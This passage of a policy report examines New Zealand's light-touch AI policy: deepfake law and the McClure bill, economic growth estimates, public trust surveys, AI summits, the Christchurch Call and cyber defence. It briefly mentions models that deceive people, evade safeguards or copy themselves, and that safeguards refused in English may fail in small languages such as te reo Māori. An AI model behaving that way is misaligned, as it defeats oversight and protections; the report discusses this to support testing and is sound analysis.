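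Even so, this case is the government's best evidence. An independent regulator used a general law to make detailed, binding rules for one technology, without Parliament passing a new law. But the regulator also decided that general principles were not specific enough, and few other regulators could do the same as he did. The Human Rights Commission, for example, can publish guidelines on hiring software but cannot make them binding.

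### Sexual deepfakes and the McClure bill

New Zealand law has a clear gap on making fake nudes of adults, though censorship law already bans sexual images of children, including fake ones. The Crimes Act criminalises making an intimate recording of someone without consent, and the Harmful Digital Communications Act criminalises posting one. But Parliament wrote both offences for recordings of real events. Cassandra Mudgway told the Science Media Centre that they require the victim to have been somewhere she could reasonably expect privacy, and a deepfake involves no such place.

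The Harmful Digital Communications Act also has a general offence of causing harm by posting something online, which can cover fakes. Prosecutors must prove that the poster intended to cause harm and that the victim suffered serious emotional distress. A student who makes a fake nude of his flatmate and shares it in a group chat as a joke might therefore escape conviction. The offence would not apply if he never shared the image.

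Most victims want the image taken down before anything else. They can ask Netsafe, which handles complaints under the Act, or complain to the website. A website is protected from liability if it forwards the complaint to the person who posted the image and removes the image within 48 hours if that person does not reply. If the poster objects, the website can leave the image up and stay protected. The Privacy Act is even less suited to these cases, because it mostly applies to organisations and its complaints process favours conciliation. Liz MacPherson, the Deputy Privacy Commissioner, thought conciliation over an intimate deepfake could itself do harm (Office of the Privacy Commissioner, *Privacy Commissioner's submission to the Social Services Committee*, 2026).

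Parliament tightened the law on posting intimate images in 2022 but did not explicitly include deepfakes. ACT's Laura McClure made the next attempt with the *Deepfake Digital Harm and Exploitation Bill* (2025). The bill would expand the definition of an "intimate visual recording" in both Acts to include recordings created, synthesised or altered without the subject's consent that appear to show her naked, in underwear, having sex, showering or using the toilet. Prosecutors would no longer have to prove that the poster wanted to hurt her. The maximum penalties would probably be the same as for real recordings, which are three years in prison for making one and two years or a $50,000 fine for posting one.

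McClure called the bill "a simple tweak to existing laws" that would create no new regulatory regime, according to Scoop's *Parliament Will Vote On ACT MP's Bill To Ban Deepfake Abuse*. She also said Netsafe received complaints about such images every day. Netsafe (2026) strongly supported the bill and praised it for building on an established framework.

In New Zealand, officials draw members' bills at random from a ballot when there is room for them. They drew McClure's deepfake bill in October 2025, as Dexter reports in *Deepfake bill gets unanimous support*. Every party supported it at its first reading on 20 May 2026, and it went to a select committee, which took submissions until 18 June.

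Some submissions found problems with the bill's drafting. The New Zealand Law Society, in *Deepfake Digital Harm and Exploitation Bill* (2026), asked how a court should decide whom a fake "appears" to show. For example, a woman might agree to appear in an altered sex video, but strangers might think it shows her classmate. The Society also warned that the wording could make it a crime to show a politician in long woolly underpants, for example to mock him for cutting pensioners' heating payments, and it suggested a defence for satire. MacPherson noticed that the bill would leave out fake versions of some images that are illegal when real, such as those taken up a skirt. A committee could fix these problems fairly easily.

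The committee was due to report on 19 November, according to the New Zealand Parliament's 2026 page on the bill, but the election came twelve days earlier. Unfinished bills lapse when a Parliament ends, but the next Parliament can vote to revive them. As of 6 December 2026 the new Parliament had not met, so the bill could not progress. Its prospects look good, because Labour has also promised to ban deepfake pornography.

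The bill is the kind of narrow fix that light-touch policy allows, but the delay is harder to defend. Parliament left the gap open in 2022, and four years later no minister had introduced a bill to close it. This one is a backbencher's bill that happened to be drawn in a ballot. It would place no new duty on the companies that make "nudify" apps or on the platforms that advertise them. McClure herself called it a "first step" in regulating AI, according to the Otago Daily Times' *Deepfake bill 'first step' in AI regulation* (2026).

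### A dangerous capability in a foreign model

Suppose an American company releases a model that can guide someone with little training through making a dangerous virus. No New Zealand law requires the company to test for that capability, tell anyone about it or withhold the model, and no regulator has the job of finding out. In the Commerce Commission's *Q and As AI webinar*, officials explained that the Fair Trading Act and the Commerce Act deal with conduct after it has happened, while newer AI laws overseas set rules to prevent harm.

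Some general laws do apply to the company. The Fair Trading Act, for example, covers overseas firms that do business in New Zealand. If the company told customers that its safeguards blocked questions about viruses, and had no reasonable grounds for saying so, the Commerce Commission could take it to court. If the company made no claims about its safeguards, the Commission would probably have no case.

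The Act also has rules on unsafe products, and it counts computer software as goods, so a minister might try to use them to ban the model. Lawyers could argue for months over whether a model running on a server in Texas is a product or a service. A ban also would not stop someone in another country from using the model to make a virus that reached Auckland.

Lawsuits deter companies less in New Zealand than in the United States. New Zealand's accident compensation scheme pays for people's injuries no matter who was at fault, and in exchange they mostly cannot sue for compensation. The system is humane and probably cheaper than litigation, but it gives AI companies less reason to worry about injuring New Zealanders.

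The government's point about New Zealand's small market is a reason to doubt that a new law would help, but someone who accepts that point can still admit that existing law does not cover the risk.

### What would settle the doubtful cases

The government's assumption holds up well for the chatbot and, now that the biometric code is in force, fairly well for facial recognition. It fails for the dangerous model and will keep failing for deepfakes until Parliament passes a bill like McClure's. Hiring is the hardest case to judge because nobody knows how often the software goes wrong.

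If regulators recorded whether AI was involved in complaints, the figures would show how common deepfakes are, because the victims usually find out. The figures would be almost useless for hiring, where a year without complaints could mean that the software was fair or that nobody could see the bias. A direct test would be much better. The Human Rights Commission could send 2,000 made-up applications, identical except for the names, through the five most popular hiring tools. If the applications with Māori names did worse, ministers would have the evidence of need that their policy calls for.

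Courts could settle narrower questions, such as whether a pricing algorithm is a firm's agent or how much data an employer has to give a rejected applicant. But someone has to bring the case, and few people would spend years in a tribunal over one lost interview. Decisions of the Disputes Tribunal, where most chatbot cases would probably be heard, do not bind later cases.

A formal review of the gaps in existing law would be quicker. The Privacy Commissioner was still waiting for one in 2025, and in June 2026 MacPherson asked for more policy work on synthetic media, including how the takedown process should work. For the review, officials could list twenty likely harms and ask each regulator which law it would use, what the victim would have to prove, and whether it had the staff to investigate. Three or four people could probably finish this in six months.

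## Will adoption pay, and is public distrust the obstacle?

MBIE expects light-touch policy to raise business investment in AI and grow the economy. But if people are holding back from using AI because so few binding rules protect them, new rules could increase its use.

### Where the $76 billion comes from

The government's main figure for AI's potential value comes from Microsoft, which sells AI. *New Zealand's Generative AI opportunity* (2024), by Microsoft and Accenture, estimates that generative AI could add $76 billion to the economy by 2038. Accenture, a consultancy, did the analysis, which Microsoft's *Generative AI* describes as "commissioned for Microsoft". Microsoft was also about to open data centres in New Zealand.

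The added $76 billion is the gain in GDP for the single year 2038, when GDP would be $571 billion instead of $495 billion, in 2023 dollars. That means growth of about 3.2 percent a year from 2023, instead of 2.2 percent. Even the baseline is optimistic, since it assumes that productivity would grow by 0.9 percent a year without AI, compared with 0.2 percent a year over the previous decade.

Accenture assessed more than 19,000 tasks in 400 occupations and judged that AI could automate 14 percent of the tasks and help workers with another 24 percent. It then used published experiments to estimate the time saved, including one in which ChatGPT cut the time for a professional writing task by 40 percent. By 2038 the average worker would save 275 hours a year, about an hour every working day. Accenture simulated which jobs people would move to as their old tasks disappeared, and treated the change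 in the total wage bill as the gain in productivity. It added that gain gradually to an existing GDP forecast.

The 275 hours are about 15.5 percent of a full-time working year, which is also the predicted gain in productivity. The estimate therefore assumes, in effect, that almost every hour saved becomes an hour of equally valuable extra work. A teacher who saves an hour a day on marking might go home earlier, which would be good for her but would add nothing to GDP. The central estimate also assumes that nobody becomes unemployed, so a payroll clerk whose job disappears always finds another, though it may be a worse one. The published method does not mention subtracting what New Zealand firms would pay American companies for the software.

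The estimate is a poor argument for hurrying, because the large gains in Accenture's model don't come from raising uptake as quickly as possible. The lowest figure, $39 billion, comes from the scenario with the fastest adoption, which takes five years. The highest, $102 billion, comes from one that takes ten years, and the central case takes fifteen. Speed alone may not explain the low figure, since firms in the fast scenario only automate and workers can't learn new skills.

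A bigger problem is that Accenture's $76 billion estimate compares a New Zealand that uses generative AI with one that doesn't, and New Zealanders were going to use ChatGPT whatever ministers did. None of Accenture's scenarios varies the law, so the estimate can't show whether light-touch policy makes the gain larger or smaller. If the policy made the eventual gain 5 percent larger than it would be under binding rules, it would be worth $3.8 billion a year. If binding rules made people more willing to use AI, light-touch policy would cost money.

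Microsoft has since made the estimate sound larger. In *Unlocking New Zealand's $3.4 billion AI advantage*, Sorenson, who runs Microsoft New Zealand, gave Accenture's range as $76 billion to $108 billion, making the original central estimate of $76 billion the minimum. The $3.4 billion in her title is a separate projection for 2035 that covers only AI applications and data centres.

### Independent estimates and recent productivity

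For some time ministers had little to compare Microsoft's figure with. *The impact of artificial intelligence*, by Mukherjee and Nicholls, assessed AI's effects for the Treasury in 2024, but only qualitatively.

The most useful independent estimate came from the International Monetary Fund in August 2026. *AI and New Zealand's Productivity Challenge* (Tavares, 2026) estimates that AI could raise annual productivity growth by 0.1 to 0.4 percentage points over the next decade. This is not directly comparable with Accenture's much higher figure of one point, because Tavares measures total factor productivity, which is how much a country produces from a given amount of labour and capital, while Accenture measures GDP, which also grows when firms buy more equipment. Tavares's three scenarios put output 6, 10 or 15 percent higher after about ten years. Accenture's central case, 15 percent higher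 by 2038, is therefore optimistic, but it matches the highest of these scenarios.

Most of the gain in Tavares's model comes from extra investment. In the lowest scenario, 0.1 points a year adds up to only about 1 percent over a decade, but output rises by 6 percent. Someone has to pay for that investment, and if foreigners own the equipment, some profits will leave the country. New Zealanders whose retirement savings include shares in foreign technology companies would get some of this back. The gains would also be uneven. Tavares estimates that 36 percent of women and 21 percent of men work in jobs that AI is more likely to replace than to help with. The scenarios are illustrative and leave out the cost of the transition.

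So far the national figures show no boom. Stats NZ's *Productivity Statistics* reported that labour productivity grew by 0.8 percent in the year to March 2025, but Newstalk ZB's *Slow-moving ship* (2026) attributed this to hours falling faster than output. Multifactor productivity, another name for the measure Tavares used, fell by 0.9 percent, as it had the year before. GDP grew by 0.8 percent in the year to March 2026, interest.co.nz reported, and the OECD forecasts growth of 1.4 percent for 2026 and 2.3 percent for 2027. None of this refutes Accenture, because a technology that takes 15 years to spread would have added very little by 2025.

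*AI in Action* says that 67 percent of respondents to the AI Forum's first survey used AI, and almost all of those reported that workers became more efficient. But the AI Forum is an industry group, and firms that answer its survey probably like AI more than most firms do. Saving workers time also doesn't always increase output.

Economists mostly attribute New Zealand's productivity problem to causes other than AI policy. Tavares places the country among the ten best prepared for AI, with regulation and ethics as its strongest area and low research spending as its main weakness. *New Zealand's productivity prognosis* (Bui, 2026), a paper for the economics institute NZIER, puts regulatory frictions and workforce trust in a second tier of causes. The first tier includes money going into housing instead of businesses, and technology spreading slowly from the best firms to the rest. Neither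 a stable AI policy nor a strict one will much help a furniture maker who can't borrow to replace old machines.

### How many people use AI

Estimates of AI use in New Zealand differ widely, mostly because they count different things. The most quoted estimate is from InternetNZ's *New Zealand's Internet Insights 2025 survey findings*, published in 2026. Its pollsters asked 1,003 adult internet users which types of AI they had used in the past 12 months, and 79 percent picked at least one.

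| Share | Who and when | What counts as use | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 79% | Adults online, November to December 2025 | Any AI in the past year, including in search engines and navigation | InternetNZ |
| 58% | The same people | Any AI at least once a week | InternetNZ |
| About 42% | The same people | A text-based tool or chatbot in the past year | Calculated from InternetNZ |
| About 40% | Working-age people, 2025 | Active use of AI tools, estimated from Microsoft's data | Tavares |
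| 84% | Desk workers, 2024 | Generative AI at work | Microsoft and Accenture |
| 67% | Larger businesses, 2024 | The firm uses some form of AI | MBIE |

The 79 percent includes people who may not have chosen to use AI, such as someone who reads the AI summary above a search result and follows a navigation app. The 40 percent is probably a better guide to deliberate use, although it could miss people who use other companies' tools. That share is high for a rich country but well below Singapore's 60 percent.

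Small firms look much slower to adopt AI, since most had no plans for it in 2024, but their staff may already use tools such as ChatGPT on their own initiative. In the Microsoft survey of desk workers, only 19 percent of those who used generative AI used tools that their employer provided.

There is no official figure to settle this. Stats NZ paused its survey of businesses' technology use in 2024 and 2025, and the government launched its strategy to raise business uptake of AI during that pause. A replacement survey planned for 2026 includes questions on AI.

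### What people distrust

The broadest evidence on trust comes from a survey by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG. For *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025), Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues surveyed 48,340 people online in 47 countries, with at least 1,001 in each, between November 2024 and mid-January 2025. Only 34 percent of New Zealanders were willing to trust AI, and 44 percent thought its risks outweighed its benefits (University of Melbourne and KPMG, *Trust, Attitudes and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, 2025).

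81 percent of New Zealanders agreed that "regulation of AI is needed". Only 23 percent thought current safeguards were sufficient, tied with Finland and Japan for the lowest share on the list. That figure is an average across four statements, including one that current law helps make the use of AI safe. Only 6 percent knew of any law or policy on AI in New Zealand, so most people were judging rules they had never heard of. The 23 percent therefore probably reflects general confidence more than the quality of the Privacy Act.

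InternetNZ's survey, a year later, showed more concern. When asked about various bad effects AI might have, 64 percent of people said they were very or extremely concerned about insufficient regulation, up from 53 percent in 2024. Among those who knew at least a little about AI, 47 percent were more concerned than excited and 12 percent were more excited than concerned. Between the two surveys, MBIE published a strategy meant to build confidence. Few people will have read it, so it probably didn't cause the increase, but it doesn't seem to have reassured the public either.

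These polls barely measure concern about catastrophic risk. InternetNZ listed ten concerns, from deepfakes to environmental damage, and Gillespie and colleagues listed thirteen, but neither list includes AI causing mass death or people losing control of it. The closest item is InternetNZ's "unintended consequences" that harm people, which concerned 58 percent, but a respondent could have been thinking of a wrong medical diagnosis. Neither campaigners nor ministers can infer from the 81 percent who want regulation whether New Zealanders fear a catastrophe. A question about catastrophic risk in InternetNZ's next survey would help a lot.

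### Why people use what they distrust

In April 2026, Lensen, Plaut and colleagues called for fairer and safer AI and pointed out that use of AI and unease about it were both rising. The two trends are compatible, since Gillespie and colleagues found that people trust AI's technical ability more than its safety, security and effect on society. Someone can find ChatGPT excellent for rewording an email and still not want a bank to use it to decide on her mortgage, because she can fix a bad email but may never find out why the bank refused her. In the Office of the Privacy Commissioner (2026) survey, 67 percent were concerned about agencies and businesses using AI and personal data to make decisions about people, up five points.

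People who use AI also learn about its mistakes. In 17 countries that Gillespie's team had surveyed before, the share of employees using AI at work rose from 54 to 67 percent between 2022 and 2024, while trust in AI fell in most of those countries. The researchers thought that seeing AI make up answers had probably led to "a healthy recalibration".

Some New Zealanders trust AI too much. In the same study, 51 percent reported relying on AI's output at work without checking it, and 46 percent had made mistakes in their work because of AI. A policy that only made these people more trusting would probably make their work worse.

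Distrust may matter more for businesses that use AI on their customers. A sponsored article in BusinessDesk reported that 62 percent of people in a survey for the phone company One NZ said they would stop using a company if they had concerns about its use of AI. Following through would be much harder for customers with no alternative, such as those in a town where the only supermarket installs cameras.

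### A barrier to remove, or a reason for rules

The government treats public distrust of AI largely as a lack of understanding that guidance and experience can fix. Its critics think people are sensibly wary of a technology that nobody is required to test. Each side can cite survey results in its favour, but neither explanation fits the results well.

People with AI training trust AI more, which supports the government's position. But concern about AI did not fall in a year when the share of New Zealanders who feel they know at least a fair amount about it rose from 25 to 31 percent.

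The critics can point to a statistical model by Gillespie and colleagues that compares predictors of trust in AI. Belief in safeguards and confidence in institutions together scored 0.62, against 0.23 for expecting benefits and 0.11 for knowledge of AI. But that top score combines confidence in the law with confidence in universities, hospitals and technology companies, so it can't show how a new law would affect trust. People who already like AI may also assume that the rules are adequate.

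Comparing countries makes the critics' explanation look even weaker. Finland and Latvia are both under the EU's AI Act, but 23 percent of Finns and 52 percent of Latvians thought safeguards were sufficient. The figure was also 52 percent in Singapore, which Lensen groups with New Zealand for its relaxed approach. Something other than AI law must explain most of these differences. The survey can't be used to judge whether the Act works, because the Act's first rules did not apply until February 2025, after the interviews had ended.

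A better test would compare uptake before and after a rule takes effect. Suppose the share of firms using AI to rank job applicants rose from 20 to 30 percent in Denmark after the EU's high-risk rules began, and from 20 to 35 percent in Switzerland, which is outside the EU. The rules would appear to have reduced Danish uptake by five percentage points. If uptake rose more in Denmark than in Switzerland, the critics' case would be much stronger. The European Commission's proposal to postpone those rules would also delay this evidence.

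New Zealand can run its own smaller test of whether rules build trust without stopping adoption. Since August 2026, every shop that uses facial recognition has had to follow the Privacy Commissioner's binding code, while banks that automate loan decisions have no equivalent code. If the Commissioner's next surveys showed that people were less worried about facial recognition but just as worried about automated decisions, and shops kept installing facial recognition, that would suggest rules can do both. If shops gave up the technology and people stayed just as worried about it, that would support the government's caution about regulating.

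A survey experiment would be quicker. A polling company could ask 3,000 people whether they would let a bank use AI to assess their loan application. Before asking, it would explain to a third of them how existing law protects them, ask another third to suppose that an independent body had to test the software, and tell the rest nothing. If the explanation made people as willing as the testing requirement did, better guidance might be enough. If only the testing requirement made people more willing, ministers who want more adoption would have a reason to regulate.

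## What can a country that builds no frontier models do about their risks?

Binding rules on how banks and shops use AI might make New Zealanders more willing to use it, but they would do very little about a foreign model that can help someone make a virus. Some people conclude that New Zealand can only follow what other countries do. Others think it can help write the international rules and has to prepare for the damage either way.

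### The two arguments

The case for following has three premises:

1. To change how companies build frontier models, a country needs either the companies themselves or a market they can't afford to lose.
2. New Zealand has neither.
3. Larger countries will test the models and write rules that New Zealand can copy.

On this view, New Zealand should focus on using AI well. The first two premises are right, at least when New Zealand acts alone. The third holds for only some kinds of protection. If British testers persuade a company to fix a model before release, New Zealanders get the fixed model too, without paying for the testing. But a British plan for running hospitals during a cyberattack protects only British hospitals. The argument therefore shows that New Zealand can do little about how companies build models, but it doesn't rule out reducing the harm those models cause at home.

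The government did not fully accept the argument either. MBIE's April and May 2025 drafts of the national AI strategy included an aim to work with partners to influence global AI norms.

The opposing case also has three premises:

1. Governments negotiate AI rules together, and small countries get a seat.
2. New Zealand has persuaded larger countries and companies to act before, with the Christchurch Call of 2019.
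3. A dangerous model could harm New Zealanders whatever their diplomats achieve.

The last premise is nearly certain and enough to justify preparing. Whether New Zealand should also try to shape the rules depends on the other two.

### New Zealand at the AI summits

Governments have held four large summits on AI since 2023. The table shows what the participants agreed about severe risks and where New Zealand stood.

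| Summit and document | On severe risks | New Zealand |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023: declaration | Frontier models could cause catastrophic harm | Absent, joined in October 2024 |
| Seoul, May 2024: ministerial statement | Models might help make biological weapons or evade human oversight | Signed |
| Seoul, May 2024: statement on safety science | Governments should coordinate research on AI safety | Not a party |
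| Paris, February 2025: statement | AI should be safe, among many other aims | Signed |
| New Delhi, February 2026: declaration | Security matters, and measures are voluntary | Endorsed |

The day before the summit at Bletchley Park, the UK Government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) still listed New Zealand as a confirmed attendee. In a Maxim Institute column, *Prizewinning Birds Vs. AI*, Baulis (2023) wrote that MBIE officials were expecting to take part as late as 29 October. New Zealand did not sign the summit's declaration because nobody represented it there, according to RNZ's *A.I safety commitment signed by 29 countries, NZ not present at summit* (2023).

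The most likely reason is that the parties were still forming a government after the October election. Baulis suggested this, as did ITP, the IT professionals' body, in *Responsible AI toolkits launched as nations release the Bletchley Declaration on AI*, but both were guessing. Baulis was not very sympathetic, pointing out that Ukraine and Israel had managed to attend. New Zealand had a caretaker government again in December 2026, so the same thing could happen if another country called an urgent meeting. Giving one official standing permission to attend would probably prevent it.

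Ten local experts commented on the summit for the Science Media Centre's *AI Safety Summit in the UK* (2023), but none discussed New Zealand's absence directly. Andrew Lensen came closest, saying that the country was "floundering" on regulation and that its politicians should watch the summit carefully. He hoped for international standards that New Zealand could use in its own rules. Hema Sridhar, of a University of Auckland think tank, wanted governments to deal with long-term risks as well as immediate ones.

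Several of the others distrusted the summit's focus. Jeremy Moses, a political scientist at the University of Canterbury, warned that companies with a stake in AI were behind much of the talk of existential risk. Albert Bifet of the University of Waikato feared that this talk would help people who want to restrict open research. Collin Bjork of Massey University noted that the summit's 45-page discussion paper did not contain the word "Indigenous". Giulio Dalla Riva, a data scientist at Canterbury, called the declaration a good starting point but was more scared of governments using surveillance software against dissidents than of superhuman robots. These comments would have put little pressure on ministers to explain why New Zealand had missed a summit on catastrophic risk.

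New Zealand joined the Bletchley Declaration on 23 October 2024, according to the UK Government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). By joining, it accepted that frontier models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and that understanding the risks is especially urgent. Judith Collins mentioned neither point in her announcement, the New Zealand Government's *NZ Joins UK Initiative For AI Safety*, which was mostly about productivity and responsible use. She did expect "important safety standards and pressure" to come from the international stage.

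The AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), which New Zealand signed, was more specific. In it, ministers recognised that a model could pose severe risks by helping terrorists make chemical or biological weapons. They also recognised the risk of models that deceive people, get around their safeguards or copy themselves without permission. They planned to work out the thresholds at which a model would be too dangerous without extra precautions, and to have proposals ready for the next summit, in France.

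Ministers also accepted a role in setting up frameworks to manage the risks of frontier models available in their own countries. This is weaker than a promise and unenforceable, but it covers countries that only use the models. New Zealand has no such framework, and a month after the Seoul summit Collins warned Cabinet against rules aimed at "speculated harms".

Later summit statements required less of their signatories. According to HCAMag's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI*, New Zealand signed the Paris summit's statement, whose priorities included open and ethical AI, innovation, good jobs and the environment. The United States and Britain refused to sign. A year later they endorsed the declaration of the AI Impact Summit (2026) in New Delhi, along with New Zealand, China, Russia and Iran. The declaration calls security in AI systems important and favours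 "industry-led voluntary measures", but it does not mention weapons or loss of control. These governments, some of them hostile to each other, could all endorse it partly because it required almost nothing of them.

New Zealand agreed to the texts, which supports the premise that small countries can take part, but the record doesn't show that it changed them. The texts also became weaker while New Zealand was taking part. In September 2026, Lensen told Tribe that the summits, like the UN's climate conferences, did not seem to have brought systemic change.

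### The International AI Safety Report

New Zealand has a more useful seat on the panel that advises the International AI Safety Report, a review of the science of advanced AI led by the Canadian researcher Yoshua Bengio. Members advise Bengio on the report's content and are supposed to promote its findings at home. As of July 2025, New Zealand's member was Gill Jolly, MBIE's chief science advisor, according to the UK Government's *International AI Safety Report*. Australia's seat was empty at the time. New Zealand was also on the panel for the 2026 edition (IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*).

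Britain last updated the list on 4 July 2025, four days before MBIE published the national AI strategy. The ministry therefore had an official advising on the world's main scientific review of the risks from advanced AI while it wrote a strategy that left out the most severe of those risks. Adding a short section on the review would have taken little effort.

AI Forum New Zealand also contributed, as one of 80 organisations invited to comment on the first full report. Eight people, including Karaitiana Taiuru, prepared its response. They explained how biased algorithms and unrepresentative data affect Māori, asked for better data governance, and suggested studying what happens as AI combines with robotics and other technologies. The response is confidential, but the Forum's summary does not mention engineered pandemics or loss of control. Few other contributors could have made the points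 about Māori, so they were probably a good use of the invitation.

New Zealand has no comparable place in the international network of AI safety institutes. Australia, nine other countries and the European Union agreed to cooperate on testing in the UK Government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), but New Zealand was not among them. It did sign a ministerial statement that offers a weaker link, providing for test data and good practice to be shared through safety institutes "or other relevant institutions". A country can join the network without having frontier developers. Kenya, which has none, became one of the first members in November 2024.

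### How the Christchurch Call worked

The gunman who attacked the two Christchurch mosques on 15 March 2019 streamed the killings live on Facebook for 17 minutes. Facebook removed 1.5 million copies of the video in the first day. Jacinda Ardern, then prime minister, worked with the French president, Emmanuel Macron, and invited companies, civil society groups and other governments to agree on what each would do. She said existing bodies "weren't equipped to deal with this problem", according to the NZ Herald.

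Governments and companies adopted the Christchurch Call exactly two months after the attack. They committed to eliminating terrorist and violent extremist content online, and to measures such as developing tools that stop people from uploading it (AI Forum New Zealand's *AI Forum NZ Adopts the Christchurch Call for Action*). The Call is voluntary and has since grown to more than 120 governments, companies and other participants, according to GZERO Media's *Hearing the Christchurch Call*.

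A later attack gives some idea of what the Call achieved. In May 2022 a gunman in Buffalo, New York, killed ten people and streamed the attack on Twitch, which cut the stream off within two minutes. That is a big improvement on 17 minutes, although Twitch might have improved without the Call. But someone had already saved a copy, which drew more than three million views on another site. The Call seems to have helped most with companies that wanted to cooperate and had staff ready to act.

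Ardern has offered the Christchurch Call as a model for AI, but an agreement on frontier models would be harder to reach for three reasons. The attack happened in New Zealand, so Ardern had a strong claim to lead and other leaders found it hard to refuse her. The Call's aim was also narrow enough that in 2019 a working group of AI Forum New Zealand could identify three basic ways that content spreads online and treat each as a target for regulation. Finally, almost nobody defended the video, and anyone could check whether a site still carried it.

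The companies were also willing, because they had little to lose by removing the video and keeping it up embarrassed them. AI companies are more willing than they used to be, judging by their chief executives' warnings in September 2026. But a company that delays a model by six months may lose customers to one that doesn't, so it has a reason to wait for its rivals to go first.

### Repeating it for AI

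In April, Lensen, Plaut and two colleagues (2026) proposed in *Could NZ's next Christchurch Call be a push for fairer, safer AI?* that New Zealand use its reputation from the Call to lead a push for responsible AI. They were worried about military uses of AI, and about how the same software can serve both consumers and armies. They challenged political leaders to commit, in an election year, to AI that serves both the economy and the people.

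The proposal is too broad to work as the Call did. Governments that agree to remove a murder video may disagree completely about fairness or weapons, and "responsible AI" can't be checked the way you can check whether a video is still online. A narrower version would have a better chance. New Zealand could ask companies to commit to letting outsiders test, before a model's release, whether it helps people make biological weapons, and to publishing whether it passed. Few governments want terrorists to have that help, and the tests would cost far less than a six-month delay, as long as the model passed.

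Britain is a more obvious leader than New Zealand, though, because it has a testing institute and hosted the first AI safety summit. New Zealand could still help recruit countries that distrust the larger powers, but it would need at least a few diplomats who understand the tests.

### Joining other middle powers

Lensen told Tribe that New Zealand's best chance of pushing for change was to recover its "moral and ethical leadership" and join with other middle powers. He took the idea from a speech by Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, at Davos in January 2026. Kevin Shedlock thought slowing AI down was unachievable, but told Mitchell that New Zealand could lead on AI systems that can explain their decisions.

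The middle-power idea is a good answer to the government's point that New Zealand's market is small. Canada, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Australia and New Zealand together have about 320 million people, nearly as many as the United States. If they all required independent testing before a model went on sale, no company would want to lose those customers. Some middle powers also make things AI companies need. South Korea makes most of the advanced memory chips, and a Dutch firm makes the machines that print the best processors.

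The hard part is keeping these countries united when the United States objects. In June 2025 Canada dropped a tax on large technology companies after President Trump broke off trade talks over it. New Zealand had abandoned its own plan for such a tax a month earlier. If neither country would risk American tariffs for tax revenue, they might not risk them for a testing rule either. But a rule that American companies already partly support would be easier to defend than a tax.

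New Zealand would add under 2 percent of the group's population and no chips, so the group's success would not depend on it. That is a reason to spend modestly rather than stay out. If joining costs $1 million a year and the rule would protect New Zealanders as much as anyone, even a slightly higher chance of success could be worth the money.

### Cyber defence

One New Zealand agency, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), already does serious work on frontier models. It is part of the Government Communications Security Bureau, an intelligence agency, and belongs to the Five Eyes partnership with the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. On 23 June 2026 its head, Catriona Robinson, and her four counterparts publicly warned that frontier AI can find and exploit software flaws at unprecedented speed. The agencies said assumptions about cyber risk could go out of date "in months,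 not years", according to Computer Weekly's *AI-powered cyber attacks may be just months away, warn Five Eyes* (2026).

Robinson also disclosed that the NCSC "is accessing frontier AI models" and working with the companies that provide them (NCSC's *Leaders of Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Call to Action on AI*). So a New Zealand agency does examine these models for cyberattack risks, though not, as far as it has disclosed, for help with pathogens. The NCSC has also published guidance for organisations.

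The NCSC judged in its *Cyber Threat Report 2026*, released on 24 September 2026, that by early 2027 attackers may have abilities that only the leading frontier models offered when the report came out. The agency handled 369 incidents of potential national significance in the year to mid-2026. It classed four as "highly significant", as many as in the previous ten years together. The trend is bad, although the NCSC did not blame AI for those four, and such small numbers can jump by chance.

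Political parties received briefings on the threat before the election, according to interest.co.nz's *'The threat to businesses & organisations is real...prepare your defences now'* (2026). The NCSC asked organisations to prepare and did not ask for new laws, which is compatible with Penny Simmonds's October warning against regulating "hypothetical scenarios". But one of the government's own agencies now expects a frontier AI risk to arrive within months, which makes it hard to call all such risks hypothetical.

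Cyber defence is New Zealand's strongest lever because the agency, staff and foreign partners already exist. Its main weakness is that the NCSC mostly gives advice, which a small business such as a dental clinic with eight staff may never read. Robinson said that the government "cannot protect every organisation from every cyber threat".

### Procurement, data centres and shared testing

The government could also set safety conditions on the AI models it buys. The NCSC is already working to build security into what agencies buy. An agency could refuse to buy an AI model unless the supplier published its safety tests and agreed to report serious flaws to the NCSC within three days.

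This contract clause would not change how anyone trains a model. If 60,000 public servants each had a $500 licence, the government would spend $30 million a year, less than a hundredth of 1 percent of Microsoft's revenue. Microsoft would not redesign a product for that, but it might well agree to email the government when something goes wrong. The government would then learn of flaws sooner and could tell hospitals to stop using the model.

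Conditions on data centres are a weaker option. Labour and National both promised some, but those cover matters such as electricity and household bills, not what the computers are used for. Parliament could require owners to report any customer who trains a very large model, but companies train frontier models elsewhere, and one that disliked the rule would stay away. A more useful condition would reserve some local computing capacity for hospitals and emergency services in case the undersea cables fail.

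New Zealand would do better to test models jointly with Australia, which has an AI safety institute, than to build its own institute. It could pay for three testers to work at the Australian institute, at about $600,000 a year on the salaries assumed earlier for an AI office. They could contribute by checking whether models' safeguards work in te reo Māori, which no other country has much reason to do. Companies train safeguards mostly in English and other large languages, and researchers have found that a model may answer a dangerous question in a small language after refusing it in English. In Seoul, ministers noted the need for tests that take account of linguistic diversity, so other institutes should welcome the results. Māori language experts would have to help design the tests and decide who may keep the data.

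### Emergency planning

Resilience planning can start from the NCSC's forecast. Suppose attackers used AI to shut down a hospital's booking system, a bank's payments and a fuel company's deliveries in the same week. Each organisation might have its own plan, but all three plans might rely on the same few security consultants. Officials could discover this in a table-top exercise of the kind Boyd and Wilson proposed, and decide before any attack who would get help first.

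Hospitals and firms that rely on AI could also practise working without it. A hospital that lets an AI agent schedule its operations could spend one day a year scheduling them by hand. If the staff can't do it, the hospital depends on a foreign model more than its managers probably realised. The practice would be just as useful if its developer withdrew the model, whether by choice or because an overseas regulator ordered it.

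## Why catastrophic-risk advocacy is smaller than in Australia

Someone has to persuade ministers to run a table-top exercise or send testers abroad, but nobody in New Zealand seems to do this full-time. Australia has a small professional lobby, a government institute that tests frontier models, and an assistant minister who gives speeches about AI systems pursuing goals their makers never intended. But Australia also has about 28 million people, compared with New Zealand's 5.3 million, so it would have more advocacy and government work on AI risk even if people in both countries were equally concerned.

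### What the gap consists of

| | Australia | New Zealand |
|---|---|---|
| Population | About 28 million | About 5.3 million |
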